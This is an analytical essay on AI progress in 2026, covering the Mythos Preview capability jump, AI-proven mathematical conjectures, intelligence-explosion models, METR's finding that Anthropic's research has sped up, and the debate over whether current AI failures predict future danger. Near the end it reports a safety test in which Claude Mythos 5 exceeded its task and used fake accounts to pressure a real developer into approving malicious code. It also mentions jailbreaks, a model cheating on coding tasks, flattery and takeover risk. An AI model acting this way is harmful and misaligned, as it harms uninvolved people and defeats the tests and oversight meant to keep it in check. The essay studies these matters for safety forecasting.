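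Epoch AI gives two reasons for the difference. Some of the early tests used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview, which really was about as good as GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. The British government's AI Security Institute has a simulated network called Cooling Tower, which no model had broken into when the May analysis appeared. The April version later broke in on three of ten attempts, and every other model failed all ten.

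The older tests had also become too easy. The May analysis relied heavily on CyberGym, where Mythos Preview was exactly on trend, but Epoch AI suspects that the best models can hardly improve on that test any more. In Anthropic's figures, Mythos Preview narrowly beat Opus 4.8 on CyberGym, by 83.1% to 78.8%, but scored 9.9 out of 16 to Opus 4.8's 5.5 on ExploitBench, a newer and harder test. A test near its ceiling compresses large differences between models, so almost any new model will look on trend.

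A flawed test can also produce the opposite error. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, barely moved for almost a year, even though models were clearly getting better at programming. OpenAI examined 138 of the problems and found that 59% were defective, many because they rejected correct solutions. With about 82 defective problems, a model could fairly solve at most about 84% of the set. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, which put it ten months ahead of a trend that the defects had flattened. It must have passed more than half of the defective problems, and *How good is Mythos?* suggests that it had memorised some of the answers. Anthropic denies that memorisation was the main reason for the improvement. Either way, ten months is probably the least reliable of the estimates for this model.

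Epoch AI found a clear jump only in exploiting software flaws, or turning a known weakness into a working attack, and was much less sure about a jump in finding them. Twenty-one organisations that used Mythos Preview reported 262% more serious flaws in May than their average for 2025, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for this work. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had paid for an equally thorough search. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked, received reports of one minor flaw and four false alarms from the new model.

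Part of this spike therefore probably came from a jump in spending. The spike still had real effects, because the programmers had to repair the flaws no matter why they were found.

### How large these jumps are

The jump on Anthropic's own line would have to be about 24 times as large to reach AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a substantial discontinuity, and the jump in exploiting software would have to be about 17 times as large. The 2007 advance in computer chess was roughly twelve times the size of the jump on Anthropic's line, and AI Impacts didn't count that advance as substantial.

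| Measure | Estimated jump |
|---|---|
| Public ECI, all companies | 1 to 2 months |
| AECI, Anthropic only | About 5 months |
| Epoch AI's hacking index | About 7 months |
| AI Impacts' threshold for "substantial" | 120 months |

The estimates grow as the measure narrows, which fits AI Impacts' finding that older technologies jumped more often in single features than in overall usefulness. Mythos Preview seems to be a real break in one skill and probably a break for one company, but it is barely a break for the field.

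A five-month jump can still matter to a developer. Anthropic had been releasing a new best model roughly every two months. Mythos Preview combined the jump with two months of ordinary progress since Opus 4.6, making it equivalent to about three releases at once. A developer that tests each model expecting it to be only slightly stronger than the last could find its safeguards out of date. But developers could still learn from weaker systems such as Opus 4.6, test Mythos Preview before its release and restrict who used it.

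### The mathematics of autumn 2026

The results in mathematics that autumn were far more surprising. On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many practical problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. Later that month OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, about how sharply waves can focus, and refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many other results in computer science, and in November the Riemann hypothesis was settled.

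People often treat events like these as proof of a sudden jump. Such events could show three different things: that experts were surprised, that AI crossed a threshold, or that progress departed from its earlier trend. Surprise is the easiest to establish and the least informative, because it depends on what people expected. The 2025 Olympiad gold medal also surprised most forecasters, although an AI system had reached silver-medal standard a year earlier.

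There were early signs in 2026 too. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026), by Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, surveyed 268 graduate students and young researchers. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen in the previous couple of months. Nearly all of them answered before OpenAI's release on 6 October, so people close to the subject were alarmed before the most famous results appeared.

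A threshold could easily explain why so many problems were solved at around the same time. Scott Alexander, whom Zvi quotes, imagines an AI with an IQ of 100 that gains one point a year. If a benchmark counts only tasks that need an IQ of 120, its score stays at zero for twenty years and then goes straight to 100%. Open problems in mathematics work much like this benchmark. Nobody gets partial credit for nearly proving the Riemann hypothesis, and famous open problems are by definition just beyond what people have managed.

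Computer-checked proofs make the threshold sharper, because a developer can let an AI try many times and keep only the attempt that works. For example, the AI might make 100 independent attempts at a proof that needs 100 steps.

| Accuracy per step | One attempt succeeds | At least one of 100 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.003% | 0.3% |
| 0.95 | 0.6% | 45% |
| 0.99 | 37% | Almost 100% |

In this example, a modest improvement in accuracy, from 0.90 to 0.99, takes the AI from almost certain failure to almost certain success. The example is much too simple, because attempts by the same AI tend to fail in similar ways, and a hard proof may depend on an idea that careful reasoning can't supply. Moshkovitz's remark about a completely new construction suggests that at least one of these proofs did need such an idea. People who hold the jump view could reasonably see that as a sign of a new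 kind of ability. But earlier models could also have had the same ability in a weaker form, enough to solve easier problems that didn't make headlines.

Showing a break in trend requires a graded measure that covers the months before and after. FrontierMath, Epoch AI's test of advanced mathematics, is better for this than a count of famous problems solved, which was at or near zero until recently. AI Impacts excludes measures that have only just left zero. On FrontierMath's hardest level, the models that Anthropic and Google released in February 2026 scored 27%, and the one OpenAI released in March scored 59%, according to Epoch AI. So AI could already do a good deal of very hard mathematics half a year before the famous results. But the best score is now 100%, so the test can't show whether the autumn models were exactly on trend or well above it.

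Anthropic reports that one of its internal models found the core of a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 16 October, ten days before OpenAI released a different refutation. If a single company had made an isolated leap, a rival probably wouldn't have reached the same result in the same month. The close timing looks more like what Christiano expects of a crowded field, in which competitors are never far behind. But both companies could still have reached a real break in the same way, for example by adopting a similar new training method.

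Whether a jump is a real break also depends on whether it is measured against past progress in AI or in mathematics. The local smoothing result implies the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room is needed to turn a needle, in every dimension. Human mathematicians did not prove the three-dimensional case until 2025. Compared with how quickly people had been settling such questions, the result is very probably a large discontinuity. Alcock and Brown's flight across the Atlantic was also a large discontinuity, although it came from steadily improving aeroplanes, and a steadily improving AI could cause a jump in mathematics in the same way. The effect on mathematicians is equally sudden whether the AI improved steadily or abruptly. The difference matters to safety researchers because tests of earlier AI systems would have given some warning only if the improvement was steady.

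### A smooth curve made of separate breakthroughs

So far the question has been whether apparent jumps hide smooth progress. A smooth trend can also hide jumps. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, propose that AI's overall ability is the product of several technologies, each of which improves slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. In their version for language models,

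ability = base model × (1 + reasoning)

with some constants left out. Base models improved quickly as developers added data and computing power. When that slowed, training models to reason took over, and because the two multiply, total ability kept rising.

Made-up numbers show how well this can conceal what is going on.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
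| Boost from reasoning | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.15 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| Total ability | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |

The total doubles every year, although the first technology has stopped improving by the end and the second didn't exist at the beginning. The bottom row alone shows no sign of the breakthrough in year three. The steady doubling depends on the second technology arriving at about the right time. If it had come two years later, progress would have stalled and then jumped, and if it had come two years earlier, the trend would have steepened.

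Ge and colleagues used the model to question METR's claim that task time horizons grow exponentially. They fitted several curves to the time horizons of 15 leading AI models released up to November 2025. A single S-shaped curve fitted better than METR's exponential and put the midpoint, after which growth slows, in June 2025. When they treated base models and reasoning as separate technologies, the midpoints were November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning. They conclude that progress may soon level off without another breakthrough, but present this as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast.

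The paper's simplest S-shaped curve has already failed. It puts the midpoint of growth in mid-2025, when the best models had time horizons of about two hours. Such a curve reaches half its final height at its midpoint, so it should level off at around four hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in the same month as the paper, had a horizon of about 12 hours. The version with two technologies is harder to test, because anyone can explain continued progress by adding a third. To make it testable, its defenders would have to say in advance what counts as a new technology.

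The criticism of extrapolation still holds despite this failure. If the smooth trend has depended on a series of separate discoveries, then extending it assumes that more will arrive at about the same rate. That assumption has been good for some years, but the curve doesn't guarantee it. Two important discoveries could come close together, or one could increase ability much more than reasoning did.

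The model also weakens one of the contrasts between the jump view and the fast-continuous view. Yudkowsky may be right that progress depends on particular missing components, and Christiano may also be right that the overall curve is smooth, if each component starts out weak and there are enough of them. Mythos Preview fits this account quite well. On Anthropic's measure, one advance added about five months' progress, and the old rate then resumed. A component that added ten years' progress would be a jump in Yudkowsky's sense, and the curve's smoothness so far is only limited evidence that no such component exists.

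## Whether AI doing AI research has pushed progress above its trend

Anthropic attributed the Mythos Preview jump to human research, but AI systems now do a growing share of the work of improving AI. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this feedback loop into three stages:

1. Better AI supplies more research labour.
2. More labour means more research gets done, unless researchers run short of computing power for experiments.
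3. More research produces better AI, and the loop starts again.

AI doing AI research can speed up progress without causing a sudden jump, and the speedup doesn't have to keep growing. Researchers find the easiest improvements first, so AI might double the pace of progress for a while and then be unable to sustain it.

### When the loop can sustain itself

The most careful recent attempt to state the condition for an explosion is by Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. He asks whether progress would keep accelerating if a company never bought another computer or hired another researcher. His model starts with an equation that economists use for research in general:

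growth in technology per year = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is the current level of AI technology, R is the amount of research being done, and δ is a constant. λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

Better technology increases R in two ways. It raises *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency*, the amount of research AI does per unit of computing power on those tasks. When A rises by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks by μ%. The model also has a number σ, between 0 and 1, for how easily extra work on one task can make up for too little on another. This gives two rates of return:

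efficiency return = λη ÷ β

capability return = λμ ÷ ((1 − σ)β)

An explosion happens only if both are above 1. If only efficiency improves, the company has a vast supply of AI labour that sits idle until humans finish the remaining tasks. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of work, but the company has to spread the same computers across them.

The smaller of the two returns determines the long-run outcome. Each doubling of the total research ever done (excluding duplicated work) multiplies the growth rate by 2^(return − 1).

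| Smaller return | Change in growth rate per doubling of past research |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | Falls by 13% |
| 1.07 | Rises by 5% |
| 1.5 | Rises by 41% |

Tadepalli estimates the capability return at 3.45 and the efficiency return at 1.07. The efficiency return is only just above the threshold, and its 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52. When he ran the model with different plausible inputs, an explosion happened in 49% of the runs. It never happened in the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress, and it happened in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, so the 49% mostly reflects uncertainty about how fast efficiency is improving.

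Tadepalli's model covers only whether AI thinking can replace human thinking. It leaves out the computing power needed to run experiments and train new models, and a shortage for either purpose could stop an explosion that the model allows. He also estimates capability from METR's time horizons, which come from tasks with a clear measure of success, and AI may be slower to learn the vaguer parts of research. But companies keep buying computers, so progress could accelerate for years even if his condition fails.

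When an explosion does happen in this model, it is perfectly smooth.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave METR free use of its models.

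METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It called this estimate very uncertain and wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own capability index, the AECI.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
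|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times |
| AECI since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, with other reasonable methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The first explanation would mean that part of the acceleration isn't real, and it resembles Ramez Naam's argument that Mythos Preview mostly let Anthropic catch up with its rivals.

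An estimate of 1.9 seems to conflict with the scores of Anthropic's public Mythos models, which rose at about the old pace between April and September. This is partly because METR's period begins in October 2025 and so includes the Mythos Preview jump, which alone would make a year's progress look about 1.4 times as fast. METR also had scores for unreleased Anthropic models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public models' scores could fit a single jump with no lasting change of pace, but thinks the unreleased models' scores rule this out.

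The data would also fit a jump combined with a steeper trend. In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that the data match a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. Anthropic's earlier figures allow a rough check. Half a year at the old rate of 13.6 points a year adds 6.8 points, the jump adds 5.8, and half a year at the steeper rate adds 11.1. The total is about 24 points, or 1.7 times the old yearly gain, which is well within METR's interval. On this reading, there is a lasting acceleration, but it is smaller than METR's headline figure.

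### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but says this is substantially uncertain. It thinks other causes probably contributed to the faster progress of late 2025. Better training methods are an obvious candidate. Epoch AI had credited reasoning models with an earlier acceleration, and further improvements in how companies train them might help explain this one. The arrival of reasoning models can't by itself explain why progress sped up again in late 2025, because they first appeared in September 2024, well inside METR's comparison period.

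Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the redacted case is stronger than the public one. That may be so, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

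Anthropic's own account was close to METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

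The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because of a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The company has to treat AI progress as dramatically accelerated once it is twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the threshold. A doubling falls well within METR's margin of error, so a rule that depends on detecting one will usually trigger late or by accident.

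### Ten days' work in one

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) explains why doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Models improve because companies use more computing power to train them and because researchers find better methods. If the growth of computing power hasn't changed, better methods have to supply all of the extra progress. If methods used to account for half of all progress, they have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate. If they accounted for two thirds, they have to improve two and a half times as fast.

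Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In the simple model Cotra uses, labour and experiments matter equally, so

speed of finding better methods = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

and tripling the speed without more computers takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share in it, Cotra gets a range of four to nine times. She then raises this to about ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

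A tenfold speed-up means that a researcher does ten days' work in one, which is more than the same company would gain from hiring ten times as many people. Anthropic's staff report a roughly twelvefold speed-up from internal models, and Cotra is struck by how closely the two figures match.

The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Cotra says her figure could be substantially wrong in either direction and people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. In a May survey by METR (2026), respondents said AI made them three times as fast at the median, but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew of earlier studies in which people had overestimated their gains.

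Cotra's calculation also implies that if ideas keep getting harder to find and the human workforce keeps growing at its old rate, AI has to help more every month just to keep progress at its present speed. The acceleration compounds only if AI's help grows faster than that. She thinks it reasonable to expect this faster growth by default, and a naive extrapolation then gives superintelligence within a year.

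### The AI Futures Project moves its dates forward

The *AI 2027* group brought its forecasts forward within a week of METR's assessment. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI's contribution alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast as before. (If AI is responsible for 80% of METR's 0.9 increase over the earlier rate, the result is 1 + 0.72, or about 1.7.) That puts the world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, the most aggressive one, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 at under 4%.

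They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. This means an AI so good that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than stop using it. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, previously saw only a 50% chance of one arriving before 2029. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

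Several methods of forecasting give similar dates.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste, or skill at choosing what to try | July to September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's help with research per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff's own reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
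| Keep only runs of the group's full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them depend on the same few months of data from one company. The last method also assumes that the model is basically right and that something unlikely happened. In Kokotajlo's version of the model, fewer than 40 of every 1,000 runs would show a speed-up as large as the one METR's figures imply, and the forecaster keeps only those runs to see what happens next in them. But the model may be wrong, and the group hasn't reached firm conclusions about why its forecast missed.

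Davidson thinks METR's findings strongly support the view that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately support the view that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence.

In recent models, a moderate rise in ability has produced a large rise in research labour, so the first stage of his loop is stronger than he had thought. He has changed his mind less about the second stage. Progress has already doubled without a shortage of computing power, which rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, but a shortage could still appear later. Some improvements may also work only in larger models, so researchers couldn't find them without bigger training runs. He adds that anyone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration should become more confident in the third stage, since the same human effort must then be producing more progress than before.

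### What Christiano now expects

Christiano now expects extremely fast progress. In an interview (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he gave about a one-in-three chance that companies will build superintelligence within a year if they don't slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover over the same year nearer 10% than 1%, and significantly higher if developers skip precautions that would slow them down. He had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen.

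Christiano seems to have changed his view about speed rather than continuity. His main short-term worry is that companies are automating AI development, which then supplies more and better research labour, the mechanism he described to Yudkowsky in 2021. On the schedule he suggested then, a first doubling of research speed around November 2026 would lead to two more in May and August 2027. His short timetable therefore doesn't depend on a missing component or sudden discovery. Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, likewise finds the world Christiano describes very close to what he might have described in 2016, apart from the timing.

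Christiano said there is "very little chance" that the transition will look smooth. In context, he meant that many things would go wrong if superintelligence arrived within a year, and that people would probably have to slow the process down. Events can be chaotic in this way even if AI progress follows a smooth curve.

He still concedes a good deal to the other side in his forecast. If superintelligence arrives in 2027 and transforms the economy soon afterwards, world output won't have doubled over four years beforehand, so the takeoff won't meet his own test for a slow one. People will also have had far less time with nearly superhuman AI than he once expected. He now wants companies to pause research into better algorithms until they can protect their models and methods from theft, partly because China could otherwise steal a superintelligence during the intelligence explosion. He doesn't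 think any single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligence under control, and hopes AI will help find one that does.

### Reasons to doubt an imminent explosion

Judgement may be the hardest part of AI research to automate. Developers can train AI to write code because a test shows within minutes whether the code works. Finding out whether a research direction was worth pursuing can take months and an expensive training run, so AI has far fewer results to learn from. METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, and AI could improve at these twice as fast as before while its judgement improves much more slowly. In the typical simulation that passes the AI Futures Project's filter, AI already has the research taste of a median researcher, but the group inferred this from the pace of progress rather than by testing the skill.

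METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. This counts against the sceptics, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding. A bottleneck may also go unnoticed until other parts of the research speed up. If experiments now take a tenth of a project's time, they will take most of it once AI has made everything else twenty times as fast.

Combined totals can also suggest acceleration where there is none. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the leading AI companies' combined revenue grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing by three to four times a year and Anthropic by ten, so the combined rate rose as Anthropic became a larger part of the total, and would have done so even if neither company had sped up. By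 November, Patel was asking Christiano why revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled. Slower revenue growth is weak evidence about what happens inside a laboratory, but it fits the normal-technology view that AI's abilities and its economic effects can change at different rates.

Even Ege Erdil, a leading sceptic, now makes fairly dramatic forecasts. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Mowshowitz is closer to Kokotajlo but still thinks a superhuman AI researcher probably won't arrive in 2027. In Mowshowitz (2026), *Quickly, There's No Time*, he warns that small differences in the rate of acceleration lead to very different dates.

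AI researchers disagreed in much the same way before METR's assessment. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Most expected AI to progress from coding assistant to independent researcher, but they disagreed about what would follow and when. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies.

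People inside the companies may know more, or they may have joined because they already expected AI to become very powerful. The interviews don't show which. The sample also isn't representative, since the interviewers invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 who agreed came through personal contacts and recommendations. Seventeen interviewees expected companies and governments increasingly to keep the AI most useful for research to themselves. This matters to the present dispute because METR's case for a lasting acceleration already depends partly on models that the public can't use.

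### What 2027 could show

The clearest test is to repeat METR's measurement in October 2027, including unreleased models. According to dprkay, METR's current trend is 29 AECI points a year, which implies about 15 a year before the acceleration.

| What happens to the pace | Points gained by April 2027 | Points gained by October 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| It returns to the old rate | 8 | 15 |
| It stays at the current rate | 15 | 29 |
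| It doubles again over the year | 17 | 42 |

Individual AECI scores can be wrong by several points, so in April it will be almost impossible to tell a steady pace from a compounding one. The difference should be obvious by October if the benchmarks are still hard enough to measure it. Similar access to OpenAI or Google would show whether the acceleration is limited to Anthropic.

Even a second doubling wouldn't prove that the loop can sustain itself on fixed computing power, because companies will have bought more computers in the meantime. To find out whether it can, Tadepalli wants better measurements of how much research AI does per unit of computing power. If this efficiency rises quickly as research effort grows, an explosion becomes much more likely. Developers could also test research judgement directly by asking AI and experienced researchers to predict which of a hundred proposed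 experiments will succeed, and then running them all.

Whether AI companies still need their human researchers at the end of 2027 is a better test of the two views than some other predictions for that year. Erdil expects that by 2027 AI will beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, so neither would surprise him much.

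A steeper trend would not by itself support the jump view. A new model would still have to score well above that steeper trend. At 29 points a year, it would have to score 29 points above the trend to count as even a one-year discontinuity.

A deliberate slowdown would make all these tests harder to interpret. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry in September to improve its models more slowly. If companies do so, the curve may flatten in 2027 even though the feedback loop could otherwise have made it steeper.

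## What facts about current systems can show about future ones

Even a perfect forecast of how fast AI will improve would not show how the improved systems will behave. The only direct evidence of that comes from today's much weaker systems. Collier thinks Yudkowsky and Soares use this evidence inconsistently, and she calls their thesis "selectively permeable to evidence". In her view, their book has to discuss current AI because the most compelling reason to expect extraordinarily advanced AI is that fairly advanced AI already exists and keeps getting better. But when current AI looks reassuring, she says, they turn to abstract reasoning about superintelligence instead.

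Her complaint is, in effect, that the failures of today's AI are good evidence of danger only if future AI will be similar. In that case, developers' successes in fixing those failures are also good evidence that future failures can be fixed.

One commenter on Harms's reply to Collier argued that the case for superintelligence doesn't depend on current AI. I. J. Good expected superintelligent machines in 1965, long before any impressive AI existed, and human brains already show that matter can be arranged to think. This is a good argument that superintelligence is possible. But Yudkowsky and Soares also use current AI to argue about what a superintelligence would want, and the dilemma still applies to that argument.

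### Grown, not crafted

In the book's second chapter, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that AI is "grown, not crafted". Developers adjust billions of numbers until a model performs well, and nobody can tell from those numbers what its goals are. They conclude that its goals will probably be strange.

Collier objects that Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he assumed that programmers would write AI by hand. He expected then that an AI's values would change suddenly and drastically as it improved itself. That argument, if it works, doesn't depend on how people build the AI.

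Two different arguments can consistently support the same conclusion. But if a hand-written AI would almost certainly have killed everyone, learning that AI is grown instead can't make that outcome much more certain. Either the older argument was weaker than it sounded, or this fact about modern AI does little to support the book's conclusion.

She adds that growing an AI may even make it safer, because developers grow it from human writing, which is full of human values. The harm chatbots have done so far has fairly ordinary causes. Some have flattered users into dependency or even psychosis, and her explanation is that flattery keeps people using the product.

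A MIRI employee who had researched flattery in chatbots replied that nobody knows enough to be confident of such explanations. In a 2023 study, training on human approval increased only some kinds of flattery, and the models already flattered users a good deal before that training. The employee's caution is reasonable, but it applies equally to anyone confident that a chatbot's motives are alien.

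### Sydney and the fixes

Yudkowsky and Soares give Microsoft's Sydney as an example of an AI that grew into an alien shape. Collier thinks it behaved like a jealous ex-girlfriend, which she doesn't find very alien. More importantly, she says, developers have largely fixed the problem. When she wrote her review, ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, and open hostility like Sydney's was "vanishingly rare". She agrees that fixes for a small model from 2023 may not work on far more capable ones, but she objects that the book describes the failure without mentioning the fixes.

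Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a safety test that shows the limits of that reassurance. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its usual protections against hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond the task and affected real people and organisations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code.

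This doesn't refute Collier's claim, which was about hostility in conversation. But after developers had nearly eliminated that kind of misbehaviour in chatbots, a quite different kind appeared once an AI had a hacking task and a live connection.

Fixes also tend to be partial. In the book's example, companies trained chatbots in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, but in 2024 asking in Portuguese still helped people get round the refusals. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* is more encouraging. The institute's testers used to need only minutes to find a general way round a model's safety rules, but on a later generation they needed several hours, roughly a 40-fold improvement. They could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested.

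### When a failure can count for more than a fix

The best answer to Collier's dilemma is that future AI may resemble today's in some ways and not in others. If developers keep using the same kind of training, it may keep producing the same kinds of fault. But a very capable AI will be in a new situation, because it will have a real chance to take over. A failure today shows that a training method can produce a fault. A fix is useful only if it keeps working in conditions that nobody has been able to test, and some faults may appear only in those conditions.

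A hypothetical example shows how uneven the weights can reasonably be. Suppose a model whose good behaviour is durable passes a certain safety test 99% of the time, and one whose good behaviour is fragile passes it 90% of the time.

| Result | Durable model | Fragile model | Effect on the odds that the model is durable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 99% | 90% | Multiplied by 1.1 |
| Fail | 1% | 10% | Divided by 10 |

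It takes about 24 passes to offset one failure, so Yudkowsky and Soares can reasonably give failures much more weight. But they have to give passes some weight too. A pass is worthless as evidence only if both kinds of model pass equally often, and then they also fail equally often, which makes a failure worthless as evidence too.

Passed tests can therefore add up as evidence, but more slowly than one might expect from the number of users. A million friendly conversations test much the same thing, so they provide far less evidence than a million different tests would.

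Giving current failures more weight than current successes is fair if someone can name what will change in future systems and explain why the fault would persist but the fix might not. It is selective to assume that the change will undo every success and leave every failure in place. By that standard, Sydney is fair evidence that a large company can release a chatbot without knowing how it will behave, but poor evidence that developers can't get rid of such behaviour once they have seen it.

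How much current systems can show about future ones also depends on how suddenly the new condition arrives. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, complains that Yudkowsky and Soares don't make clear why they expect a clean break between AIs that are safe to study and the first one that is too powerful to stop. He suspects they have in mind something like the leap from chimpanzees to humans. Without such a break, he thinks, using each generation of AI to make the next one safer could remain useful.

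If progress is gradual, some of the new conditions that future systems will face will probably appear in weaker forms first. Mythos 5 could not have taken over the world, but it had an opportunity to harm strangers over the internet, and AISI found out how it acted.

### Whether any evidence could refute the argument

In a November 2025 essay, Barnett and colleagues argue that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligence and none that anyone can test on earlier systems. They compare it to theology. Barnett and his colleagues have a stake in the dispute because they run Mechanize, a company whose work critics say will destroy the world.

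Barnett and colleagues' main example is Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that an AI's friendliness reveals very little about its goals, because developers trained it to sound friendly and many different goals could produce the same behaviour. Barnett and colleagues answer that someone could say the same about a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies might be part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence. They add that OpenAI made its models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them, noticing problems and patching them.

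People trust the colleague's cookies because they have a great deal of experience with colleagues who could have poisoned them and didn't. The comparison leaves out that nobody has any such experience with AIs capable of taking over the world.

The book's online supplement cites failures of real systems, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on coding tasks and Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares say that such failures are to be expected if AIs have alien drives, but not if it is easy to make AIs nice. Barnett and colleagues reply that every item on the list is a human kind of bad behaviour. That may be true, but humans have behaved badly in so many ways that it is hard to imagine AI misconduct without a human precedent, so their "human drives" theory is not easy to refute either. As one reader of the essay remarked, a human who became superintelligent could also be disastrous,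 so evidence that AIs have human drives would be only limited reassurance.

Another reader defended arguments that don't start from experiments. The reader wrote that some dangers may not appear until AI is very capable, so a sound logical argument that they will appear is a reason for concern even if no current model shows them. The reader also complained that when researchers do produce dangerous behaviour in a laboratory, critics dismiss the experiment as artificial.

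An argument can be older than the evidence and still be correct, and the basic case that an AI with the wrong goals would resist being switched off doesn't seem to have ever depended on language models. But someone who defends the theory this way, and so doesn't count good behaviour by current AI against it, can't treat bad behaviour as strong evidence for it.

"Unfalsifiable" is nevertheless too strong. The supplement's list is real evidence against the view that making AIs nice is easy, because the list would be much shorter if developers had found it easy. But the list is far from enough to establish that a superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, and the dispute is mostly about the many positions between these two views.

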